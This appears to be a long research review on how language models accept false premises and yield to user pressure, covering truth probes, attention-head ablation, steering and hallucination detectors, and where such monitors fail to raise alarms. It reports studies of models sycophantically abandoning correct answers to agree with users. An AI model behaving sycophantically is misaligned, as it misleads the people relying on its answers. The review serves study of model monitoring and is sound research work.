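s = a·w + b·c

Let w be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let c be +1 if the statement agrees with the earlier text, −1 if it contradicts that text, and 0 if the text has no bearing on it. On general questions c is 0, so with a = 2 true statements score 2 and false ones −2. If the conversation has accepted a falsehood, then c = −w on that topic, and the score becomes (a − b)·w. The monitor is supposed to raise an alarm at negative scores:

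| Weight on agreement (b) | General falsehood | Falsehood the conversation has accepted | Alarm for the accepted falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 3 | −2 | +1 | No |

General falsehoods score −2 in every row, so adding more general control questions would not reveal the failure. Retraining on opposite-day prompts may not reveal it either, because those prompts reverse answers without discussing the topics of the test questions. With the largest weight, the probe would also flag the model's correction of the falsehood, because the true statement would score −1.

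In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a method that translates hidden states into vocabulary to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. In the original model, these words appeared well above their normal level when the prompt contained a false fact in a special tag. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the tag before each document. Afterwards, false facts in the tag that the model had never seen produced no stronger a signal than true ones. The model could still distinguish real things from invented ones about as well as before, and its scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, so a monitor that checked only these abilities would have found nothing wrong.

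Even so, the fine-tuned model's acceptance was fairly shallow, since it gave up the false facts under pushback more readily than models trained on documents about a single fact. A model may therefore show no internal objection to a premise and still abandon it when challenged. A false premise also doesn't always suppress the signal, since the original Qwen3-8B still registered the false facts. A single question about Einstein's 1920 prize is closer to that case than to a long conversation in which the model has repeatedly endorsed the wrong year.

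Context also makes it harder to label a monitor's test cases. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume that it holds in another. Telling Google's Gemini in its prompt that it was a different model, Qwen, appeared to change what Gemini actually believed about itself. Asking a model about a fact in a fresh prompt can show that it has the knowledge to reject a false premise, but not that the knowledge is still active twenty messages later.

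The chakras results show that control questions on the topic itself would be more informative than general ones. But asking questions inside the conversation can also change the signal. Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user asked the model to review the earlier answers and the model criticised them. The margin on chakras partly recovered but stayed below what guessing would give. The margin on general facts unexpectedly fell, even though the model still answered about 95% of those questions correctly.

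Steering is also unreliable in long conversations. The researchers found a direction, just before the answer, that pushed Gemma 3 towards "yes" in an empty prompt. After the chakras conversation, the same push moved its answers on that topic towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still worked roughly as intended. Testing only on the consciousness conversation would have made the intervention look safe to use in long contexts.

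## The attention heads blamed for accepting false premises

In a transformer, only attention moves information from one token to another. If a wrong year in a question changes the answer, attention heads must have carried information about that year to the tokens where the model produces the answer. Yuan and colleagues were the first to claim in detail which heads are responsible. They concluded that a few heads in the early layers disturb the model's recall of the correct fact, and they fixed many wrong answers by disabling those heads. Their experiments show fairly well that the heads affect the answers of two Llama 2 models, but it is much less clear whether the heads have anything to do with checking the premise.

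### What counted as a wrong answer

The facts that Llama 2 had stated correctly came from Wikidata, a public database. Each had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein", "was awarded" and "the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". The researchers inserted the subject and a false object into templates, four about prizes and four about films. One film template asks why a film came out in the false year. Another asks for the main characters and mentions the false year only in passing.

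An answer to one of these questions counted as correct if it contained the original object, which for films is the true year. This makes the 13-billion-parameter model's fall from 100% to 24.3%, its average across the four film templates, harder to interpret. When the question asked why the film came out in the false year, 52.1% of the answers contained the true year, but only 0.8% did when it asked for the main characters. A list of characters doesn't need a year, so many of those answers may have been accurate lists that left the error uncorrected without relying on it. The same model scored 4.8% on the prize templates, which all ask what the person won the prize for. A model can also answer that without naming the right prize.

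### Measuring one head at a time

Free-form answers are hard to trace to individual heads, so the researchers gave the model a blank to fill. After each question, the prompt continued with a sentence about which object goes with this subject and relation, "according to my knowledge". After the question about Einstein's 1920 prize, the right completion is 1921. They measured each head's influence on this completion with three runs:

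1. They ran the model on the original question and stored the output of every head.
2. They replaced the false year with "XX", ran the model again and stored the new outputs.
3. They returned to the original question, gave one head its output from the second run, and held all the other heads at their outputs from the first.

The head's influence is

E = s₃ − s₁

where s₁ and s₃ are the model's scores for the right completion in the first and third runs. If 1921 scores 5.0 in the first run and 5.8 in the third, E is 0.8. The head's response to "1920" was lowering the score for 1921 by that much.

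In the seven-billion-parameter model, the most influential heads were mainly in the first half of the network, and a few stood out from the rest. The researchers picked the heads that most often exceeded a threshold across the questions and called them false premise heads. Their method for disabling them, FAITH, sets the output of each chosen head to zero, but only at the tokens of the false detail. This is how it changed the share of correct answers:

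| Model and questions | Heads disabled | Original model | With FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, prizes | 5 | 14.4% | 38.6% |
| 7B, films | 5 | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| 13B, prizes | 20 | 4.8% | 24.3% |
| 13B, films | 15 | 24.3% | 59.0% |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 20% from constraining about 1% of the heads corresponds to the 13B model's result on prizes. That gain was 19.6 percentage points, the smallest of the four.

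Disabling random heads barely changed the 7B model's score on film questions (46.2%, compared with 46.5% for the original), so the improvement depends on which heads are disabled. In that model, disabling heads chosen on prize questions worked about as well on film questions as disabling heads chosen on film questions. The 13B model was less consistent, scoring anywhere from 38% to 63% on film questions depending on which prize template the researchers used to choose the heads. On prize questions, a method that steers the model's hidden states did nearly as well as FAITH (23.6% against 24.3%), so targeting individual heads had little advantage there.

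### Carrying the year or failing to check it

These results show that the heads influence the answer, but it is harder to establish this way that they cause the model to accept the premise by disturbing its recall. The second run removes the false year from the question, so any head that carries information about the year will give a different output, whether or not it disturbs recall.

Suppose one head copies "1920" to where the model writes its answer, and a later component compares it with 1921. Disabling the copying head raises the score for 1921 because the model no longer has 1920 to repeat, but it also removes the year the later component needs for its comparison. The model now gives the right year but can no longer detect that the question contained a wrong one. The influence score makes the copying head look responsible, though the failure may be in the comparison.

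The scoring can't distinguish these cases, because it counts any answer that contains the true year as correct, whether or not the answer points out the error. A better test would count explicit corrections separately. It would also disable the same heads on questions with true premises, including some with facts the model doesn't know, since Yuan and colleagues tested only questions with false premises. The model should still use a correct date supplied by the user if FAITH improves checking, but should start to ignore such dates if FAITH makes the model worse at reading them.

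The fill-in task has a similar problem because it asks the model directly for a fact. The researchers assume that a model that accepts a false premise will probably also fill the blank incorrectly. FAITH's success on the original questions gives this assumption some support. But a head that affects recall when the prompt asks for a fact may not determine whether the model checks for an error when the prompt asks for something else.

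FAITH also chooses the heads in a way that doesn't match how it disables them. In the third run, all the other heads keep their stored values. If those values are the heads' full outputs, as is usual in such experiments, a change at the token "1920" can't reach the end of the prompt, because no other head can pass it on and the multi-layer perceptrons work on one token at a time. The influence score would then measure only what a head adds at the last token, where the model fills the blank, but FAITH disables the head at the false year. The comparison with random heads shows that the selection is useful, but the scores don't explain why disabling the heads at the false year helps.

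Other measurements in the paper complicate the picture of the middle layers. On the prize questions, Yuan and colleagues estimated how strongly different parts of the question affected the completion in each layer. The false object had the most effect in the early layers, and the subject, such as Einstein's name, became more important in the middle ones. This shift was larger when the model went on to answer wrongly. They interpret it as the model trying to validate its knowledge against the disturbance. If so, the model may attempt something like a check that fails to prevent the wrong answer. But more influence from Einstein's name could also just mean that the model is retrieving facts about him.

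A more basic limitation of FAITH as a fix is that it disables heads at the false detail, so someone has to know which detail is false. The templates provide this in the experiments, but a monitor would have to find the false detail, which is most of the monitor's task.

### Disabling the published heads in other models

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tried FAITH on four newer models. It was one of several methods in a study of the trade-off between catching false premises and disputing sound ones. They used four collections of questions: CREPE, from a Reddit forum; (QA)², from search queries; Syn-QA², built from Wikidata; and Cancer-Myth, about common misconceptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the answer ignored or reinforced the false premise. The table gives the percentage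 of false-premise questions with that grade, first without FAITH and then with it:

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE | 65 → 61 | 69 → 69 | 55 → 57 | 48 → 48 |
| (QA)² | 56 → 55 | 46 → 46 | 50 → 53 | 47 → 48 |
| Syn-QA² | 21 → 18 | 33 → 24 | 18 → 19 | 32 → 34 |
| Cancer-Myth | 95 → 97 | 94 → 95 | 90 → 91 | 94 → 95 |

The percentage fell in four of the 16 comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in nine. All but one of the changes were four points or less.

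This is probably not a failed replication, because Wang and colleagues did not search for false premise heads in each model. Their paper describes disabling the heads reported in 2024 for the film questions, on the grounds that those heads had transferred from one set of questions to another. But that transfer was within a single Llama 2 model, and none of the four models in the retest is a Llama 2 model.

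A head's position means nothing outside the model it comes from. The attention part of a layer adds up the outputs of its heads:

a = o₁ + o₂ + … + o_H

Swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves this sum unchanged, so their numbering is arbitrary. Which head ends up with which function depends on the random starting weights and the course of training. The 2024 paper identifies two heads by position in the 7B model, the 23rd in the second layer and the 16th in the sixth. There's no reason to expect the 23rd head in the second layer of Qwen2.5-7B to do the same thing, especially since that model has 28 heads per layer instead of 32. The positions can't be assumed to carry over to Llama 3 either, because Meta trained it separately from Llama 2.

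Work on a different signal supports this. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, selected the heads whose attention best predicted wrong answers in each of three model families. No head position was selected in all three.

The retest therefore disabled some heads in each model, but probably not heads with the function that Yuan and colleagues had measured. The retest paper does not list the heads or state whether it disabled them at every token or only at the false detail. Disabling them only at the false detail is impossible for many natural questions, because no particular word states it. For example, one CREPE question asks how anything can happen if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, which wrongly assumes that both forces act on the same object.

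Given these gaps, the retest shows that a fixed list of head positions does not work as a general remedy. The small changes it found resemble the 2024 result for random heads, as expected if the positions were effectively random. The retest does not show whether heads found separately in each model would help, or whether the original result holds in Llama 2 under the stricter grading. Answering those questions would require repeating the search in each model and disabling the resulting heads at the false detail, with random heads from the same layers for comparison.

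The one larger change, Llama 3 on Syn-QA², doesn't show better checking either. The share of false premises that the model ignored or reinforced fell by nine points, but the share of sound questions whose premises it wrongly rejected rose from 31% to 40%. Disabling the heads seems to have made the model more likely to object in general, rather than better at telling false premises from sound ones.

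### A high weight is not influence

Yuan and colleagues also tried to explain how the heads cause errors. They examined the attention weights of the two heads they name, using one example from the film questions for each. Both heads attended mainly to nearby tokens, and the researchers concluded that the heads ignore the connection between the false year and the film. Attention weights are weaker evidence for this explanation than an intervention would be.

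A head's output at one token is a weighted sum:

o = Σ p_j v_j

Here p_j is the attention weight on token j, and v_j is the value vector, which holds what the head copies from that token. Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its weight on "1920" and 0.2 on "Einstein". If their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 3), their contributions to the head's output are (0.07, 0) and (0, 0.6). Nearly all of the output comes from "Einstein", despite its smaller weight.

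A head can make a large contribution without changing the answer, because later layers may not use that contribution or may cancel it, or another head may supply the same information. This also applies to heads that attend to a user's expression of doubt.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. In that case, the weight often goes to a token such as the marker at the beginning of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing even with nearly all of its weight there. A map of the weights would still make the sink look like the head's strongest connection.

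In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention is not explanation. They studied recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on tasks such as classifying reviews. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, such as the effect of removing a word. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, so neither set of weights seems to be the reason for the prediction.

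Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year that attention is "not not explanation". They objected that the alternative weights had been found one input at a time, so a trained model might never produce them. They then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This sometimes worked, but the resulting weights were less useful to a simpler model than the original ones. On some of the tasks, giving every word equal weight worked about as well as learned attention, so those tasks were a poor test. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

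The reply is persuasive against the general claim that attention explains nothing, but an individual attention map isn't reliable until tests show that the weights matter for that model and task. The problem is probably worse in large language models, where information from a word can pass through hundreds of heads in dozens of layers before it affects the answer. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that raw weights in deeper layers tend to become nearly uniform and correlate only weakly with other measures of importance. One remedy, attention rollout, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input word reaches the output. It accounts for indirect routes between words but leaves out the value vectors.

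This criticism doesn't undermine the main result from 2024, because that result comes from replacing and disabling the heads' outputs. The estimates of how much each part of the question matters also use more than raw attention, since they multiply each attention weight by how much a small change in it would affect the prediction. The explanation that the heads "disregard" the subject has weaker support. Observing that two heads attend to nearby words, without comparing them to harmless heads in the same layers, doesn't show that this attention pattern causes the false answers.

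### Attention as a warning sign

A signal can predict errors without causing them, and that may be enough for a monitor. Several recent detectors use attention this way to find hallucinations.

van Dijk measured how concentrated each head's attention is. With T tokens to attend to, the measure is

D = log T − H

where H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal. With four tokens, D is 0 if each gets a weight of 0.25 and log 4, or about 1.39, if one token gets everything. The detector averages D over the tokens of the answer for each head, and a probe combines the averages into a prediction of whether the answer is correct.

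Across three models with three to seven billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia questions and 0.89 to 0.91 on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. On school mathematics, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 depending on the model. Simple properties such as answer length predicted correctness poorly on the trivia questions, so the detector wasn't just measuring those. But it had no clear advantage over hidden states on trivia. It scored 0.835 on the Llama model, while an earlier study's hidden-state probe scored 0.850 on the same model.

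The heads that contributed most to the prediction were not essential to it. Removing the top 50 from the probe's input raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, so many other heads must carry much the same information about errors. This is compatible with the finding that five heads had a large effect in Llama 2, because removing a head from a probe's input does not disable that head in the model. Van Dijk describes the signal as predictive and does not claim that it causes the errors.

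Attention over the prompt alone, before the model wrote anything, gave an AUROC of 0.77. A signal this early would be useful for a false-premise monitor, but the questions were mostly ordinary ones, and the signal may only reflect how hard they were.

A more demanding test is whether attention adds anything to a model's other signals. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) ran this test with small models that read a source text and another model's finished answer, then predict whether the text supports the answer. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on three collections, for 12 settings in total. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of bad answers a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1.

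Adding attention features raised F1 significantly in six of the 12 settings, covering all four models on the RAGTruth dataset and the two largest on HaluBench, and never lowered it significantly. On RAGTruth, attention significantly improved a detector that used only word probabilities for all four models, but it significantly improved one that already used hidden states for only two. On HaluBench, the largest model's F1 rose from 0.742 with hidden states alone to 0.791 with attention added. So attention contains some information that a probe on hidden states misses, but the benefit depends on the data. Collecting the attention features added only 16% to the eight-billion-parameter model's processing time on a text of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% on one of 35,000.

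The researchers first had to clean HaluBench because a classifier that saw only the text of each answer reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the original version. HaluBench had passed Hussain and Kantarcioglu's check for text similarity, so passing one check for shortcuts does not rule out others. The high scores of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's trained probes on HaluBench may partly reflect the same clues in the wording.

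These detectors also reveal little about whether the model that wrote the answer checked anything, because they measure attention in the model that reads the answer.

### Supported by the question, false in the world

The type of error matters too. Hajji and colleagues distinguish extrinsic hallucinations, where a model lacks or fails to recall a fact, from intrinsic ones, where the answer contradicts or goes beyond the text in the prompt. They compared attention-based scores with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

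Their attention scores build on a method called RAUQ, which uses the observation that in some heads, attention to the previous token drops when the model is making a mistake. It keeps a running confidence for each token:

c_t = α·p_t + (1 − α)·A_t·c_{t−1}

Here p_t is the probability of the token the model chose, A_t is the attention weight on the previous token, and α sets the balance between the two parts. With α = 0.5, p_t = 0.8 and a previous confidence of 0.9, an attention weight of 0.6 gives a confidence of 0.67, while a weight of 0.1 gives about 0.45. Hajji and colleagues also tried versions that average the attention to all earlier tokens or to the whole prompt.

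Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic hallucinations, but it did badly when the prompt contradicted itself, apparently because the model gave much the same wrong answer each time. On a collection of self-contradictory passages, it scored an AUROC of 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, slightly worse than guessing, while the best attention-based versions reached 0.72. The difference is useful, but 0.72 is still too low for reliable detection.

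An answer that accepts a false premise doesn't clearly belong to either category. When a question mentions Einstein's 1920 prize, the prompt conflicts with the model's memory. Under the definition of intrinsic hallucination, a model should follow a prompt that contradicts the real world, and one of the test collections rewards it for doing so. This rule makes sense for summarising a document, but in the Einstein example it counts repeating the false year as correct.

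The detectors from Volodichev and colleagues have the same limitation, since they test whether the supplied text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If that text includes the user's claim that Einstein won the prize in 1920, it may fully support an answer explaining what he did to earn it. A detector working as intended would then not flag that answer.

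## User pressure: what changes inside a model when it gives way

A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may lack the knowledge to reject it. Researchers can test this by asking the question twice, first without the user's opinion and then with it. If the model's answer changes from correct to wrong, it had that knowledge, at least when it wasn't under pressure. This makes sycophancy one of the easier settings for finding uncritical acceptance, although a user can also give a model good reason to change its answer.

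### Agreeing with an expert

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected cases in which Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer under user pressure. They first recorded its answers to multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and mathematics. They then asked again, adding a short biography of the user (a physics professor at Stanford, for example) and the option the user believed was right. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. It switched less often when its first answer was correct or when it had been confident.

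The researchers paired each of these answers with a case where the same user endorsed the model's original choice. The model agrees with the user in both cases but contradicts its earlier answer in only one, so a probe that detects only agreement can't tell the two cases apart.

They then tried probes trained on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction (such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and moral judgements. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind and worked well on the other four. On the sycophantic answers, the AUROC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

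A probe trained on sycophantic answers scored above 0.95, so the signal was present. A single probe trained on all the datasets together also did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that hidden states contain some truth directions that work for one kind of statement and others that work for many, which they call the truthfulness spectrum. A probe trained on one kind of statement learns a mixture of these directions, and the mixture can fail on other kinds even when a more general direction exists.

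However, the general direction cannot be tracking truth alone. In one dataset, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest and labelled its true statements as lies because they broke the instruction. A direction that works on both this dataset and ordinary facts must combine truth with what the prompt calls for, much as the early layers combine truth with negation. Finding this direction also required labelled examples of sycophancy, so joint training doesn't show that a monitor would detect a kind of pressure absent from its training data.

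The answer format may explain part of the failure at 0.55. The model's answers read "I believe the best answer is (D)", which is true or false only in relation to the options listed earlier, while most of the truth probes were trained on complete statements. Testing the probes on wrong answers the model gives to the same questions, with no user opinion in the prompt, would show how much the format matters.

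### Comparing probes by their scores

To explain which probes transfer, the researchers compared their directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every direction in the space of hidden states equal weight, but hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others. They therefore weighted the comparison by how the test data actually vary:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

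Here w and v are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the earlier example with hidden states of (3, 3) and (−3, −3), the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give a score of 3 for the first state and −3 for the second, so their reweighted similarity is 1.

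This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the second probe was trained on the test dataset and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it should rank them well too. The measure also requires labelled data from the new dataset, so it can explain a failure to transfer but not predict one. It does support the earlier caution about low cosines, which applies to the low cosines Azizian and colleagues found but not to their direct tests of transfer.

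### Before and after chat training

The gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods seems to grow when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. These probes used a stronger penalty on large weights than the earlier ones, and in two Qwen models the difference appeared only with that penalty.

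Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. Their experiment shows that chat training produces both the shift and the increase in sycophancy, but not that one causes the other. Their steering experiment doesn't establish causation either, because it used factual questions with no user opinion. For sycophancy, the paper supports the claim that a probe can decode the signal if it was trained on examples of sycophancy, but leaves open whether the model uses that signal.

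### Steering against doubt

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 (four billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion) questions from TruthfulQA, then responded to each answer with a mild objection such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The objection contains no argument and no alternative, so it gives the model little reason to change its answer. After the objection, Gemma 3 went from right to wrong on 21% of the questions and from wrong to right on 11%.

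Probes on Gemma 3's hidden states at layer 15 distinguished conversations where the model gave way from those where it held firm with up to 99.6% accuracy. Only a few attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, were similarly informative. But the examples include the model's second answer, which often opens with an apology when the model gives way, so some of the accuracy may come from that wording.

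The researchers then steered the models away from the directions the probes had found. The table shows the percentage of initially correct answers that the models abandoned:

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Prompt telling the model to stay truthful | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
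| Multi-layer perceptrons, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Multi-layer perceptrons, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Full hidden state, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models and clearly beat steering in random directions, which is evidence that the signal in those heads affects whether the model gives way. In other parts of the models, steering had little effect even where probes were accurate. The benefit of steering was smaller on two other sets of questions, at 1 to 8 percentage points, and on one of them the prompt worked about as well as steering for Llama 3.2.

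Attention heads may be a convenient place to intervene without holding any special information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) scanned every head in eight models and found them informative only to the extent that the full hidden state was. It also reports that a usable direction for giving way appears only above a certain model size, so small models may be a poor guide to large ones.

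Genadi and colleagues found that the most informative attention heads concentrate on the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the least informative heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. The researchers suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection, but steering changes a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so it can't work by changing those weights. A head that attends to an apology will also carry information about the apology, which may be why probes on that head do well. The researchers treat the attention patterns as correlational.

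They also compared their direction with a truthfulness direction published by Kenneth Li and colleagues. The average cosine was −0.22, and the two directions shared 32% of their top 32 heads, a limited overlap but more than the 12% expected by chance among Gemma 3's 272 heads. Steering towards truthfulness made Gemma 3's answers more accurate both before and after the objection but did not change how often it gave way. Steering against sycophancy made it give way less often and had little effect on its first answers. These steering results support a partial separation between answering correctly and standing by the answer, which is not quite the same as the separation between checking a premise and continuing from it.

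### The layer where the user's answer pulls ahead

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tried to locate where in the network a user's opinion overrides the model's answer. They added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, though this includes questions they would have got wrong anyway.

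The researchers applied the model's output weights to the hidden state after each layer, as if the network ended there. This gave each option x a score l_x, which they rescaled:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

The most favoured option scores 1 and the least favoured scores 0. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the correct option and the user's option scored about the same through the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion in the prompt. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulled ahead if the opinion was absent, and the user's option pulled ahead if it was present. The opinion's influence was dominant from about layer 19.

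This turning point is approximate. The rescaling hides how far apart the scores are, since 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 produce the same four values as 2, 5, 8 and 11. Earlier layers may also have determined the outcome in a form that the output weights can't yet decode.

With the opinion in the prompt, the correct answer never gained a strong lead in the curves. "Overridden" therefore seems to be the wrong word, because it suggests that the model first arrives at the correct answer and then abandons it. The pattern looks more like the disturbed retrieval that Yuan and colleagues proposed for false premises than like a model detecting a conflict and answering anyway.

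A patching experiment could test whether layers 16 to 19 are decisive, but Wang and colleagues patched layer 32, where the overall output probabilities differed most between prompts with and without the user's opinion. Replacing that layer's hidden state with the one from the prompt without an opinion reduced sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced it. But layer 32 is the last layer and feeds straight into the output scores, so patching it is almost guaranteed to change the answer and reveals little about where the user's opinion took effect. The layer-by-layer account is therefore good evidence that a shift in preference can be read from the model's layers, but weak evidence about what causes it.

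### What remains of the correct answer

Even if the correct answer is never the model's leading candidate, the model may still represent the user's claim as false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared how models agree with false claims, such as a user's belief that 18 − 12 = 5, and with true ones, using only problems whose answers the models knew. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (a cosine of about 0.99) and almost perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). From layer 20 to 30, these directions separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97.

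The two kinds of agreement differ by definition in whether the user's answer is true, so an ordinary truth signal could explain why they separate. Either way, the model's middle layers still distinguish false answers from true ones when the user proposes them. But the model almost never gave way on these easy problems without steering, so the sycophantic answers were examples of the behaviour rather than the model's own lapses. Ying and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting answers that the model itself had changed.

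Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement raised the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, while the largest change in any other measured behaviour averaged 1.0 point. Steering against the direction for genuine agreement reduced genuine agreement without making the model more sycophantic. These results show that the directions affect the output, and that in this setting a model's agreement with false claims can change without affecting its agreement with true ones.

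### The user's claim as evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether giving way has much to do with pleasing the user. They argue that models revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in a prompt, and that sycophancy occurs when a model gives too much weight to an unsupported opinion.

A Bayesian calculation shows that changing a right answer to a wrong one can be reasonable. Suppose a model gives the right option a 70% chance, one wrong option 20% and two others 5% each. A source that is right 90% of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, names the 20% option. That option's chance rises to 87%, so the model should switch, even though the source is wrong this time. If the source is right only half the time, the option's chance rises to only 43%, and the model should keep its answer.

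Shapira and colleagues tested four frontier models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on questions they had answered correctly. They attributed the same wrong option to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models changed their answers much more often for credible sources than for the user, and they were more likely to follow a source when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

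An unsupported claim was still more persuasive coming from the user than from an acquaintance. Wang and colleagues similarly found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe". However, their smaller, older models barely responded to whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert. How well a model weighs credibility may depend on the model and on whether the credentials belong to the user or an outside source.

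To test for approval-seeking, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions, and separate checks showed that the models understood the difference. This is evidence against the idea that the models tailor each answer to their audience. It doesn't rule out that training on human approval gave them a habit of agreeing, since such a habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

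If this account is right, in some sycophantic answers the model does compare the user's claim with its own knowledge, but weighs the two badly. Llama 3.3 70B switched less often when it was confident, which fits this account. It also fits a simpler mechanism, in which the user's statement adds a fixed amount to the score of the option it names. If the correct option leads by 3 and the statement adds 2, the model keeps its answer; if the lead is 1, it switches. This mechanism doesn't require any part of the model to represent the claim as false.

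### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues next looked for the weights behind this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the model's loss ℓ on 512 sycophantic answers, where a higher loss means that the answer becomes less likely:

change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

They excluded weights that seemed important for other tasks and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million. On new questions, Llama then gave way 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Setting random weights of similar size to zero had almost no effect. Scores on general tests mostly stayed within a few points of the originals.

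The same removal also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, even when a source would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the weights selected for sycophancy. When they selected weights for factual recall, the overlap was only about 1%. This is evidence that the models use some of the same weights to give way to a user and to accept a correction.

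Vennemeyer and colleagues could change a model's agreement with false claims without changing its agreement with true ones, which seems to conflict with the result from Shapira and colleagues. But the true claims in Vennemeyer's experiment matched what the model had already learned, so it could agree without correcting an error. Shapira's test is harder because it requires that correction.

The shared weights may also have a narrower role than weighing evidence. In Llama, removing them cut a source's influence, measured as the change in log-odds, by roughly half when the source named the correct option, but by about 15% when it only doubted the model's wrong answer. Many of these weights may therefore help the model adopt an option named in the prompt. In Qwen, the influence of both kinds of source fell by a quarter to a third, so copying a named option is a less complete explanation there.

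The overlap makes it harder to reduce sycophancy without making a model stubborn. In a test that mixed helpful and misleading suggestions, Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and credible sources 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. A low sycophancy score alone doesn't show that a model checks claims well.

A probe for sycophancy had an AUROC of 1.0 and an accuracy above 98% on the kind of pressure it was trained on. When the user instead pushed back after the model's answer, the AUROC was still around 0.8, but accuracy at the original cutoff fell to 50%. As with Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers, the ranking transferred better than the cutoff, which is a problem for any monitor that has to raise an alarm during a conversation.

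### Different signals, shared heads

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found in *Gotta Catch them all* that separate directions do not always indicate separate machinery. They gave the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 three personas that agree with users for different reasons: to keep the peace warmly, to win approval through flattery, or to avoid conflict. Across 948 situations, the replies were hard to tell apart, and a classifier that read only the text reached 57.8% accuracy, but the hidden states separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

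A probe can easily separate personas perfectly when each has its own system prompt, so another test dropped the personas and used situations meant to provoke each kind of agreement. A probe still reached 96.7%. But the situations also differ in content, so the probe may have recognised the kind of pressure rather than the kind of sycophancy.

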